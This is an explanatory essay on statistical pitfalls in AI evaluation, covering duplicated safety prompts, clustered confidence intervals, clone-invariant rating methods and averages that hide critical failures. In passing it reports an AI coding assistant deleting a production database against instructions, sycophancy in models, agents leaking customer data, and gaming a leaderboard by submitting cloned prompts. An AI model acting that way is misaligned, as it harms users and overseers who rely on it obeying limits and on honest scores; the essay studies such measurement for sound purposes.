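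Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with a known true success rate and counted how often each kind of interval contained that rate. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. When the questions came in clusters, intervals that accounted for the clustering also contained it too rarely on small tests.

For independent items, they recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that doesn't shrink to zero width when every item passes or every item fails. For 40 passes out of 40, the Wilson interval is about 91% to 100%.

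For clustered items, the paper uses a Bayesian model in which a system has an overall success rate θ and each cluster has its own rate. A second number, d, determines how closely the cluster rates gather around θ. A program draws many candidate pairs of θ and d and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of passes in every cluster. It then resamples the pairs according to those weights, and the middle 95% of the resampled θ values form the interval.

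In Bowyer and colleagues' clustered simulations, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. It had an advantage because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. When they changed the spread of true success rates to break that assumption, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones and often did better.

The disagreement with Miller is narrower than it looks, because Miller's three benchmarks have between 250 and 1,045 clusters. A team with 500 items from ten templates has only ten clusters, too few to rely on those examples.

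### A corrected margin around an inflated score

None of these corrections changes the score. In the log where only the passing rows have extra copies, the score stays at 92.3%, and the clustered standard error is 2.6 points, only slightly more than the naive 2.3. The corrected interval runs from 87.2% to 97.4% and still excludes 75%.

The correction is small here because the formula multiplies distances from the average, and the copied passes have raised the average close to their own score. A log that repeats only passes is an extreme example of cluster size being related to the results. Noonan warns that clusters need separate analysis when the two are related, because this can change both the variance and the population that the rows represent.

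Averaging within each item before averaging across items corrects for exact copies. The 40 items count equally again, and the score returns to 75% with a standard error of 6.8 points. An evaluator can treat near-duplicates similarly, by averaging within each template and then across templates, but this gives every template equal weight, which may not suit the test's purpose.

### Zero failures in 520 prompts

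Copies matter most when a safety test finds no failures at all, because the strength of that result depends entirely on the number of independent prompts. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. (Dividing 3 by n, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer.) If the 520 prompts are really 52 prompts repeated ten times each, and the copies of each prompt always give the same result, then n is 52 and the bound is about 5.6%. Readers of a report that said only "no failures in 520 prompts" could not see this tenfold difference.

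Kaur instead asks how often an unsafe model would get a clean result by luck, leading Kaur to wrongly certify it as safe.

 The table gives Kaur's probabilities of this false certification for suites of 520 and 2,100 prompts, along with the same calculation for 52.

| True failure rate | 52 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 59.3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
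| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

A model that fails on 1 in 100 prompts would almost certainly be caught by a test of 520 independent prompts, but more often than not it would pass a test of 52 prompts copied ten times. Keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes 299 independent prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can provide good evidence about common failures but are far too small for rare ones.

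Most clusters fall between independent prompts and exact copies. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for the bound, because the formula needs a whole number of independent trials. The alternative is a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from cluster to cluster. For 52 clusters of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1, using the effective sample size gives a bound of about 1.1%, and the beta-binomial model gives about 0.8%.

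Both calculations need a value for r, which can't be estimated from a run with no failures because the results don't vary. The clustered standard error is also zero in that case. The evaluator has to estimate r from the results of another model that failed some of the prompts, or assume the worst case, r = 1, and count each cluster once.

The unit of counting matters even when there are some failures. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 describes a test on 328 harmful prompts, four of which drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* repeated both numbers. Four out of 328 is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur considers this an informative result about prompts.

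But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and users receive individual responses. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so Kaur can't recover the rate per response. Dividing four by 1,640 would mix prompts with responses. If a prompt counted as a case whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card also says that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts, a sign that responses to the same prompt are correlated. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found none that reported how its results were correlated.

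### Repetition in safety datasets

The number 520 comes from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, many of which are reworded versions of one another. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a competing benchmark, counts only 58 unique behaviours in AdvBench. If each behaviour counted as one independent prompt, a test with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 5% instead of 0.57%.

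*Intent Laundering* (2026) reaches a similar count by measuring how similar the requests are to each other. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests are nearly identical to others in the set. At 0.85, only about 11% are unique, or roughly 57 of the 520. By comparison, nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is unique at 0.85.

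The exact share depends heavily on the similarity threshold, which has no agreed value. AdvBench reaches 85% uniqueness if only requests with a similarity of at least 0.99 count as duplicates. Comparing AdvBench with GSM8K at the same threshold is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

AdvBench's effective sample size is probably between 58 and 520 prompts, and it will differ from one model to another. Rewordings of a request can add evidence because a model may refuse one wording and comply with another. *HarmBench* acknowledges that different phrasings can be highly informative, but it leaves them out of its test set because it treats rephrasing as part of an attack on the model.

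Repeated rows are especially harmful in safety evaluations because the datasets are already small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used sets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some researchers test on subsets of 40 or 50. Even 150 independent prompts leave wide uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on half of them, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues also describe the prompts in AdvBench and in XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, as highly repetitive in structure.

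A second benchmark may add less evidence than you would expect from its size. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench cover a narrow range of requests and partly overlap.

### Redundant criteria in a rubric

Repetition can also occur within a single item, when criteria in its rubric reward the same thing. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an essay rubric with five points for clear writing, five for clarity of prose and five for being easy to understand, so one quality earns 15 points.

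Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five sources to develop a list of common rubric faults. Redundant criteria appeared in 26.3% of the human-written rubrics and 23.3% of the AI-generated ones. With so few rubrics, the difference means little, but the fault is evidently common in both groups. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a rubric had redundant criteria 86.7% of the time.

Qi and colleagues suggest testing for redundancy by removing one criterion and checking whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. By this test, criteria can depend on each other without being redundant. For example, a program has to compile before it can pass its unit tests, but the two checks provide different information.

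Redundant criteria can raise or lower a score, as copied records did in KDD Cup 99. The agent that met two of the four refund criteria scored 50%. Adding a second version of a criterion it met would raise its score to 60%, while adding a second version of one it missed would lower it to 40%. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) limits rubric writers to one criterion per fact or cultural property, because repetition would inflate the penalty for a single mistake.

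Correlated criteria are harder to judge. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scores agents on five criteria. Across 210 attempts, the correlations between pairs of criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60. The paper concludes that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities instead of five. Yet each criterion still contributed to the decision to accept or reject an answer, three of them by blocking answers that fell below a threshold. Deleting a criterion because it usually agrees with the others could remove the only check that catches a particular failure.

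Researchers disagree about what to do with such overlap. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends pruning redundant criteria and adjusting the weights so that highly correlated ones don't dominate the total. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has language models write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, deletes only exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria because a language model that merged them could introduce its own biases, and because agreement between roles that proposed them independently may be a sign that they are important.

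That second reason is plausible when the roles are independent, but one language model playing several roles may just tend to repeat itself. Even when the agreement is meaningful, an evaluator can express it more clearly by keeping one version of the criterion and giving it a larger weight. Readers can then see how much it counts and decide whether they agree.

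## Can a scoring rule be made immune to copied tests?

Suppose system A scores 90 and 40 on two tasks and system B scores 50 and 70. On average, A leads 65 to 60. If the evaluator adds a copy of the second task, B leads 63.3 to 56.7, although neither system has changed. Averaging the two copies together first would restore A's lead, but the evaluator has to spot the copy first.

Near-copies of a test are harder to spot than exact copies and can distort scores as much. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which adding a minor variant of one task reverses the ranking of three agents.

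| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Average without variant | Average with variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

A rating method is clone invariant if adding a copy of a task or a system leaves every existing rating unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a method would let evaluators include every test they have without removing repeats. It would also defeat deliberate cloning. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to a prompt, anyone can submit any prompt any number of times, so someone could raise a model's rating by submitting many versions of a prompt it answers well.

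The plain average isn't clone invariant, and neither is Elo, the chess rating system that Chatbot Arena uses. Balduzzi and colleagues take three agents, A, B and C, that beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and so have equal Elo ratings. Adding a copy of C puts B 126 points above A, because B usually beats C and A usually loses to it.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which takes the task weights from a two-player game. One player picks a system and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. Both can pick at random, with any probabilities they choose. They reach a Nash equilibrium when neither can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The task player's probabilities at that equilibrium become the weights.

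In the opening example, let w be the probability of the first task. The expected scores are

A: 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w

B: 50w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 20w

If A's expected score were higher, the system player would always pick A, and the task player would respond by always picking the second task, where A is weak. The same reasoning applies to B. The two scores must therefore be equal at equilibrium, which gives the first task a weight of w = 3/7 and the second 4/7. Both systems then score 61.4. The system player picks A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, so the task player gains nothing by favouring either task.

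A copy of the second task gives the task player another way to make the same choice. The original and the copy share a weight of 4/7, and any split between them is an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues always use the most even (maximum-entropy) equilibrium, so each gets 2/7. Both systems still score 61.4.

The paper's formal version is a game between two identical players, who each pick both a system and a task. A player's payoff is the score of their own system on the opponent's task, minus the score of the opponent's system on their own task. When both players use the same strategy, the conditions for equilibrium are the same as those above.

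The weights depend on the units of the scores. In a study of Atari games, Balduzzi and colleagues first rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. Doing the same here would change A's scores to 1 and 0 and B's to 0 and 1, which would make each weight 1/2.

Adding the table's near-copy of task 3 also leaves the method's weights and scores unchanged. With or without it, task 1 gets a weight of about 70%, task 3 about 30% and task 2 zero. Agents A and C tie at 85.06, just ahead of B at 85.

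That isn't guaranteed for every near-copy. If the copy in the opening example were one point harder for A, it would get all of the second task's weight and the original would get none. The systems' scores would barely change, from 61.4 to 61.3, but Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the data can make the equilibrium jump.

Nash averaging resists easy tasks as well as copied ones. If both systems scored 95 on a third task, the task player would never pick it. But a broken task on which every system scores zero would take all the weight, and every system would tie at zero. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as its data. In a suite of pass/fail items, a single item that every system fails would cause this tie.

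### Games with more players

Nash averaging needs two players with directly opposed interests. Comparing language models can involve three players, two choosing models and one choosing a task, and their interests may partly coincide. Such games can have many separate Nash equilibria that give different ratings, and adding a copy might change which one a program selects.

Marris and colleagues avoid this problem by rating each choice according to what a player would gain by switching to it. They use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint plan that assigns a probability to every combination of the players' choices. No player can expect to gain by abandoning the plan and always making one fixed choice. For a choice c, the expected gain is

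gain(c) = average of (payoff from c − payoff from the planned choice)

where the average is over the plan and the other players keep to it. A program finds the plan that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the gains that can't go any lower, and repeats the process for the others. The final gains are the deviation ratings, and none is above zero, because no switch pays at equilibrium. Adding a copy creates more possible plans but no new combinations of gains, so the ratings stay the same.

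With two directly opposed players, deviation ratings equal Nash averages minus a constant. In the opening example, A and B both have a deviation rating of 0. A third system that scored 50 on both tasks would have a Nash average of 50 and a deviation rating of −11.4.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a language-model benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each pick a model, and a third picks a task. The first two each receive their own model's score on the task minus the other model's. The third receives the size of that difference, so it gains most from tasks that separate the models and nothing from a task that is equally hard for all of them. Four models from 2024 tie for first place: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each has different strengths, such as code generation for Claude and summarizing for Gemini.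 Marris and colleagues consider the tie reasonable, since ranking models with different strengths requires an assumption about which strengths matter. A model that did at least as well as another on every task could never be rated below it.

### Who decides what a task is worth?

An evaluator who uses Nash averaging gives up control of the weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues accept that there may be good reason to disagree with the result. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) show how strange the weights can be. They applied the method to eight agents' scores on 54 Atari games. Only four games received any weight, and four agents tied for first. When they added scores for a human and for an agent that acts at random, again only four games received any weight, but just one of them, Breakout, was from the original four.

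Their results on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language-model agents, are harder to defend. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on a household task, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Ties like this follow from the method, because every system that the system player uses at equilibrium has the same score. This weakens one of the main findings of Balduzzi and colleagues. They found that human players tied with the best agents on Atari, and took this as a sign that agents had not yet achieved better-than-human performance. The tie shows that some mix of games removes the agents' advantage, but not that this mix is the right one.

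Lanctot and colleagues also object in principle to clone invariance for tasks, since it prevents an evaluator from making a task count for more by including it more often. This objection is less persuasive than the AgentBench result, because the evaluator can get the same effect more openly by giving the task an explicit weight, as with rubric criteria.

 

An evaluator could, for instance, compute Nash averages for privacy and for routine requests separately, then combine the two with published weights.

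Lanctot and colleagues would replace the game with an election. Each task acts as a voter that ranks the systems, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Scores on different tasks don't need a common scale, every task counts, and the evaluator can give some tasks more weight. Several of these voting rules are immune to copied systems but not to copied tasks, because a copied task adds a vote. In the opening example, the first task votes for A and the second for B, so a copy of the second gives B a 2–1 win.

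### How much repetition do composite scores contain?

These drawbacks may be worth accepting if composite scores contain a lot of repetition. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure it with a statistic called effective dimensionality (ED). They start from a table of models and their benchmark scores and subtract each benchmark's average, which leaves only the differences between models. A standard matrix calculation then splits the variation into independent directions. If λᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, then

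ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If all the variation lies along one direction, the ED is 1. If it is spread equally over six directions, each share is 1/6 and the ED is 6. ED describes how many distinct ways the models differ, unlike effective sample size, which describes how precise a score is.

The Open LLM Leaderboard v2 averages six benchmarks, but their ED across its 4,576 models is only about 1.7. One direction accounts for 75.6% of the variance, which by itself keeps the ED below 1.75. Two of the benchmarks, the reasoning test BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96, so the average nearly counts one result twice.

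Removing MMLU-Pro changes the ED by less than 0.02 but drops the leading model to fourth place and moves 1,477 models by more than 100 places. Sha and Zhao also tried 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of them, and in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal.

The number of categories in a benchmark is a poor guide to its breadth. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software tools, has 20 categories but an ED of 1.5. BigCodeBench has one category, practical coding, and an ED of 29, although only about eight of its directions can be distinguished from chance.

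Sha and Zhao describe ED as a screening statistic, not a count of abilities, and its value depends on which models are in the table. Large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, which makes benchmarks look alike when a table contains both. Scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR correlate at about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard. In a subset of 188 models that overrepresents well-known ones, the correlation is −0.64. Someone choosing among those 188 would lose useful information if an evaluator merged the two benchmarks.

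In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) analyzed scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the spatial skills that robots need. Two pairs of benchmarks were close substitutes, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. Both benchmarks in the second pair test whether a model can point to a place in an image. When they merged each pair into a single column, 22 models moved at least three places in the ranking. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places and GPT-4o rose nine.

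They don't present the merged ranking as the correct one. Merging any two pairs would change the weights and move some models, so the 22 moves can't all be attributed to redundancy. Also, about half of what the 12 benchmarks share appears to be general skill with images and language, which a buyer may well want to count.

Repetition inside a benchmark can also change rankings. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied four language benchmarks with 8 to 14 models each. They shuffled each model's results across the prompts for comparison and found that prompts resembled each other more in the real data than chance would explain. But shuffling also erases differences in difficulty, so part of the resemblance may exist only because some prompts are easier than others.

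Ailem and colleagues then grouped prompts with similar results and reweighted them, which moved some models by up to five places. Under random weights, the top two models on ANLI, a test of logical inference, swapped places about half the time, so they were evidently too close to separate. On a news-summarizing benchmark, the order of the models almost never changed.

Similar wording explained little of this, predicting similar results only on the summarizing benchmark. On ANLI, prompts had similar results when models failed them for the same reason, such as being unable to add up losses. An evaluator who removes similarly worded prompts could therefore keep most of the repetition.

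### Weights based on similarity

Strict clone invariance covers only exact copies, so, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, it guarantees nothing once someone alters a copy slightly. In their approach, the evaluator chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and tasks close together share weight. Every task keeps some weight, and a small change to a task changes the weights only slightly.

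Berriaud and Wattenhofer also prove that no rule can both preserve each group's total weight and treat nearly identical tasks alike. Suppose one task is far away from a group of three. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, natural sharing gives the distant task 1/2, the third task 1/4 and the close pair 1/8 each. If the three are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. As the group shrinks, the two arrangements become almost identical, but their weights remain different. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep equal treatment and require only that adding a near-copy leave the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged.

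*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026), a follow-up they wrote with Supanat Wangsutthitham, also proves that under every clone-robust rule that works from a network of similar tasks, adding one task can sometimes raise the weight of another. Someone who knows the rule might still be able to favour a task by adding a different one.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested a simple version of similarity weighting on real scores. A language model turns each benchmark's description into a vector, and the distance dᵢⱼ between two vectors measures how different the descriptions are. The weight of benchmark i is 1/ρᵢ, where

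ρᵢ = Σ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²)

The sum runs over all benchmarks, including i itself, and h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as neighbours. A benchmark with no neighbours has a weight of about 1, and a benchmark and its exact copy have 1/2 each. In the opening example, these weights restore A's lead of 65 to 60, provided the two original tasks have very different descriptions. Nash averaging gives a tie on the same data.

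Lin and Lin used scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, with about 90% of the possible scores missing. They added four copies of each of eight benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under similarity weights. The protection was incomplete, since the largest move under similarity weights was 44 places.

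Missing scores can reverse the benefit of similarity weights. A benchmark and its four copies each get a fifth of a full weight, so if a model has a score only on the original, that benchmark counts for a fifth of what it should. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, similarity weights moved models by an average of 0.76 places, compared with 0.68 for equal weights. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it reports, which cut the average move to 0.15 places.

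Similarity weights didn't significantly improve predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation, so the case for using them is that they resist copying. The weights depend on descriptions of the benchmarks, and Lin and Lin did not verify that benchmarks with similar descriptions measure the same thing.

### Copies and critical items

None of these methods accounts for how serious a failure is. Suppose one customer-service agent protects a customer's address but fails the greeting item, while another passes the greeting item but gives the address away. With only those two items, Nash averaging gives each item a weight of 1/2 and each agent a score of 50%. Deviation ratings also tie the agents, because swapping both the agents and the items leaves the table of results unchanged. Similarity weights treat the items equally too, because the distance between them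 is the same in both directions.

Effective dimensionality could make a critical item look dispensable. If only one model in a thousand fails the item, it adds almost nothing to the variance between models.

If an evaluator included ten versions of the address item to give it more weight, a clone-invariant rule would cancel the effect of exact copies, and a similarity rule would reduce the weight of close ones. Someone has to mark the item as critical instead, and the scoring rule has to use that mark, for example by denying approval to any system that fails the item.

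## Why does an average hide a critical failure?

An average is a compensatory rule, meaning that good results can offset a bad one. In a suite of n items, each failure lowers the score by 1/n, whatever its consequences, and one more pass elsewhere makes up for it. Giving away the home address lowers the customer-service agent's score by 2.5 percentage points on the original 40 items, but by only half a point after someone adds 160 easy ones.

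An average across categories can also hide a failure in one of them. Suppose a system scores 98, 97, 96, 99 and 10 in five categories. Its average is 80, the same as that of a system that scores 80 in every category. Adding five more categories with scores of 98 raises the average to 89, even though the system still scores 10 in the category it failed.

A high average can hide a very low score when there are many categories. If m categories have an average of A, one of them could score as low as 100 − m(100 − A), or zero if that is negative. With an average of 95, the lowest possible score is 75 for five categories, 50 for ten and zero for 20.

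### Items with unequal consequences

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that accuracy doesn't distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. One of their examples is a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, which would count as one failed item in a test suite.

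An average can hide a critical failure even when each item is graded strictly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. An agent passes a task only if it meets every condition, so one that issues the right refund but also alters another customer's record fails. That failure lowers the average by 0.2 points, the same as forgetting the refund would.

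An average can also hide a faulty grader. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, had a language model judge 54 outputs and compared its labels with his own. The labels agreed 66.7% to 98.1% of the time, depending on the type of label. But the judge's risk labels never matched his on the outputs he had marked as risky. Most outputs weren't risky, so a judge that gave every output the most common risk label would have agreed with Reynolds more often than this one did. The test had only 18 distinct items and one person's provisional labels, so we can't tell from it how common such judges are.

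### Weak categories and user groups

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial models on 226 prompts in ten safety domains, using a tool from Contreras's own company. On average, the models responded safely to 73.2% of prompts, but their scores in individual domains ranged from 100% down to 8.7%, where one model responded safely to 2 of 23 prompts about sexual content. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall score, 86.2%, but scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. Its median domain score was 97.8%, so the median would have hidden this weakness even more than the average did.

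Haiku's privacy score is 10 out of 22, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 27% to 65%, which is imprecise but still well below 86%. It is less clear how dangerous the failures were. Contreras counts impersonating a public figure as a violation, while a developer might regard it as satire. Contreras ran the tests in May and June 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

The domain breakdown was more informative than the ranking. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Contreras found no significant difference between any two models' overall scores, but privacy scores were significantly lower than scores in seven of the other nine domains.

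In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' weakest results fall below their averages. They tested 13 open-weight models on 100 scripted conversations of four turns each. Each conversation combines one of ten risk areas with one of ten ways a risk can emerge over several turns. In one of these, the user builds a relationship with the chatbot and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy. An automatic judge scored each conversation from −2 (clearly helps the user do something dangerous) to +2 (safe and helpful).

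The median gap between a model's overall average and its average on its two weakest mechanisms was 0.73 points. The leading model, GLM-4-32B, averaged 1.31 overall and 0.15 on its two weakest.

Chance probably explains much of the median gap. Each mechanism has only ten conversations, and the lowest two of ten noisy averages will be below the overall average even if all the mechanisms are equally hard. Judging from the published confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly half a point. The differences between mechanisms were highly significant across the 13 models, so the mechanisms do seem to differ in difficulty, but by less than 0.73 suggests.

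A more convincing example comes from the benchmark's 715 single-turn items, 15 of which involve meeting online contacts or other unfamiliar people offline. Every model gave responses that made the risk worse on at least nine of the 15. InternLM2.5-20B, the best model on the single-turn items, did so on 12 of the 15 but on only 14.8% of all the items. The average hides these failures because the 15 items have only about 2% of the weight. The counts may be somewhat too high, because the automatic judge was harsher than a human annotator in 38 of their 40 disagreements.

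### Groups that nobody has labelled

Contreras and Wang's team could find weak areas because their items had category labels. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues studied the harder case, where such labels don't exist. A single diagnosis often covers several visually different conditions, and a model can do badly on one of them without lowering its overall score for that diagnosis much. The researchers call these unrecognized subgroups hidden stratification.

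Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They examined an existing model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The model had an AUC of 0.87, meaning it gave an X-ray with the condition a higher score than one without it 87% of the time. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The radiologist then labelled the images by whether they showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

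About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had chest drains, so the overall score mostly reflected the model's performance on patients who were already being treated. The model was worst at finding the untreated cases, which can be fatal.

In another dataset, a model detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. It missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures overall.

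Not every weak subgroup is critical. A model for bone and joint X-rays had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but Oakden-Rayner's team doubt the gap matters clinically, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which low scores should count against approval.

Medical evaluators have since taken up the idea. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls results on subsets an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But breaking results down by age, sex or hospital may not reveal the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures don't always match the information developers have about each image.

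Averaging over several AI systems can hide failures too. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in six models. It compares using each model directly with using it in a "map-reduce" setup, which splits a task among several calls to the model and combines the answers. With map-reduce, the average rate of non-sycophantic answers rose by about two points. A company using Claude Opus could not see from that average that Opus's rate fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Part of these changes may be an artefact, since the setup often removed the multiple-choice options from the questions.

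### Errors in opposite directions

Pooling harmful and harmless requests into one score can hide whether a chatbot is too permissive or too cautious, and an overall refusal rate is even less informative. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. One refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, while the other refuses 50 of each. Both refuse half of all requests, although the second answers more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) criticizes overall refusal rates for this reason and measures the two kinds of error separately.

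Accuracy is better here because it would give these chatbots 90% and 50%, but it still merges the two kinds of error. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests systems that check cases for molecular tumor boards, panels of experts who use genetic tests to guide cancer treatment. The systems label each case as supported, partially supported or unsupported. One system based on GPT-4o had a safety score of 90.1, close to the 92.4 of the paper's own system. The GPT-4o system recognized 98% of the unsupported cases, but it mislabelled all 60 partially supported ones, calling 31 supported and 29 unsupported.

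The paper's own over-refusal rate has a similar flaw. It is the share of partially supported cases to which a system gives any other label. The GPT-4o system therefore has an over-refusal rate of 100%, even though it was too permissive in 31 of the 60 cases.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out if an evaluator averages the answers themselves. If a chatbot rates ten minor complaints one level too urgent and ten emergencies one level too low, its average urgency rating is correct even though all 20 answers are wrong.

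Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, both overestimated and underestimated the urgency of cases when researchers tested it. According to Medical Economics, it recommended a doctor's visit in nearly 65% of cases where home care would have been enough, and it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It did best on cases of medium severity, so a test made up mostly of those would have given it a much better score. The 960 responses came from 60 patient descriptions, each presented in 16 ways, so the percentages are less precise than the number of responses suggests.

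### Repeated runs of one item

An agent may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. If its chance of passing is p and the runs are independent, its chance of passing all k runs is pᵏ. Researchers average this chance over all the items in a suite and call the result pass^k. When k is 1, pass^k is the ordinary average pass rate.

Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k.

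| Agent's results on ten items | Average pass rate | Chance of passing an item eight times in a row, averaged over items |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes eight, never passes two | 80% | 80% |
| Passes each item 80% of the time | 80% | 17% |

If an evaluator runs an item n times and the agent passes c times, the usual estimate of pass^k for that item is the number of ways to choose k of the c passes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight passes in ten runs, for which the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. An agent with a true pass rate of 80% has a 17% chance of eight straight passes. The two figures differ because the estimate, though correct on average, is very noisy. It would be 100% if the agent passed all ten runs, 20% if it passed nine and 2.2% if it passed eight, so ten runs of one item are too few to estimate pass^8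 well.

Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times on 18 models. Three of the results show how much the average can leave out:

| Model | Average pass rate | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus leads Kimi by only nine points on average, but it is reliable on 2.7 times as many tasks. An agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 could still fail it later, since the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%.

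Suppose the customer-service agent protects the home address 95% of the time. If the suite runs that item once, it will most likely record a pass and no critical failure. But someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the address. An agent that always reveals it is more dangerous, but one run would catch it.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found many intermittent results of this kind in small models. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four models, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). Qwen3-8B refused most often, in 92.5% of its responses, but for 27.7% of the prompts its responses did not all get the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Changing the temperature caused some of this variation. With the temperature fixed and only five runs per prompt, the model's labels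 varied on 12% to 19% of prompts. Inconsistent grading also caused some of the variation, and the least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, which are not the most dangerous kind.

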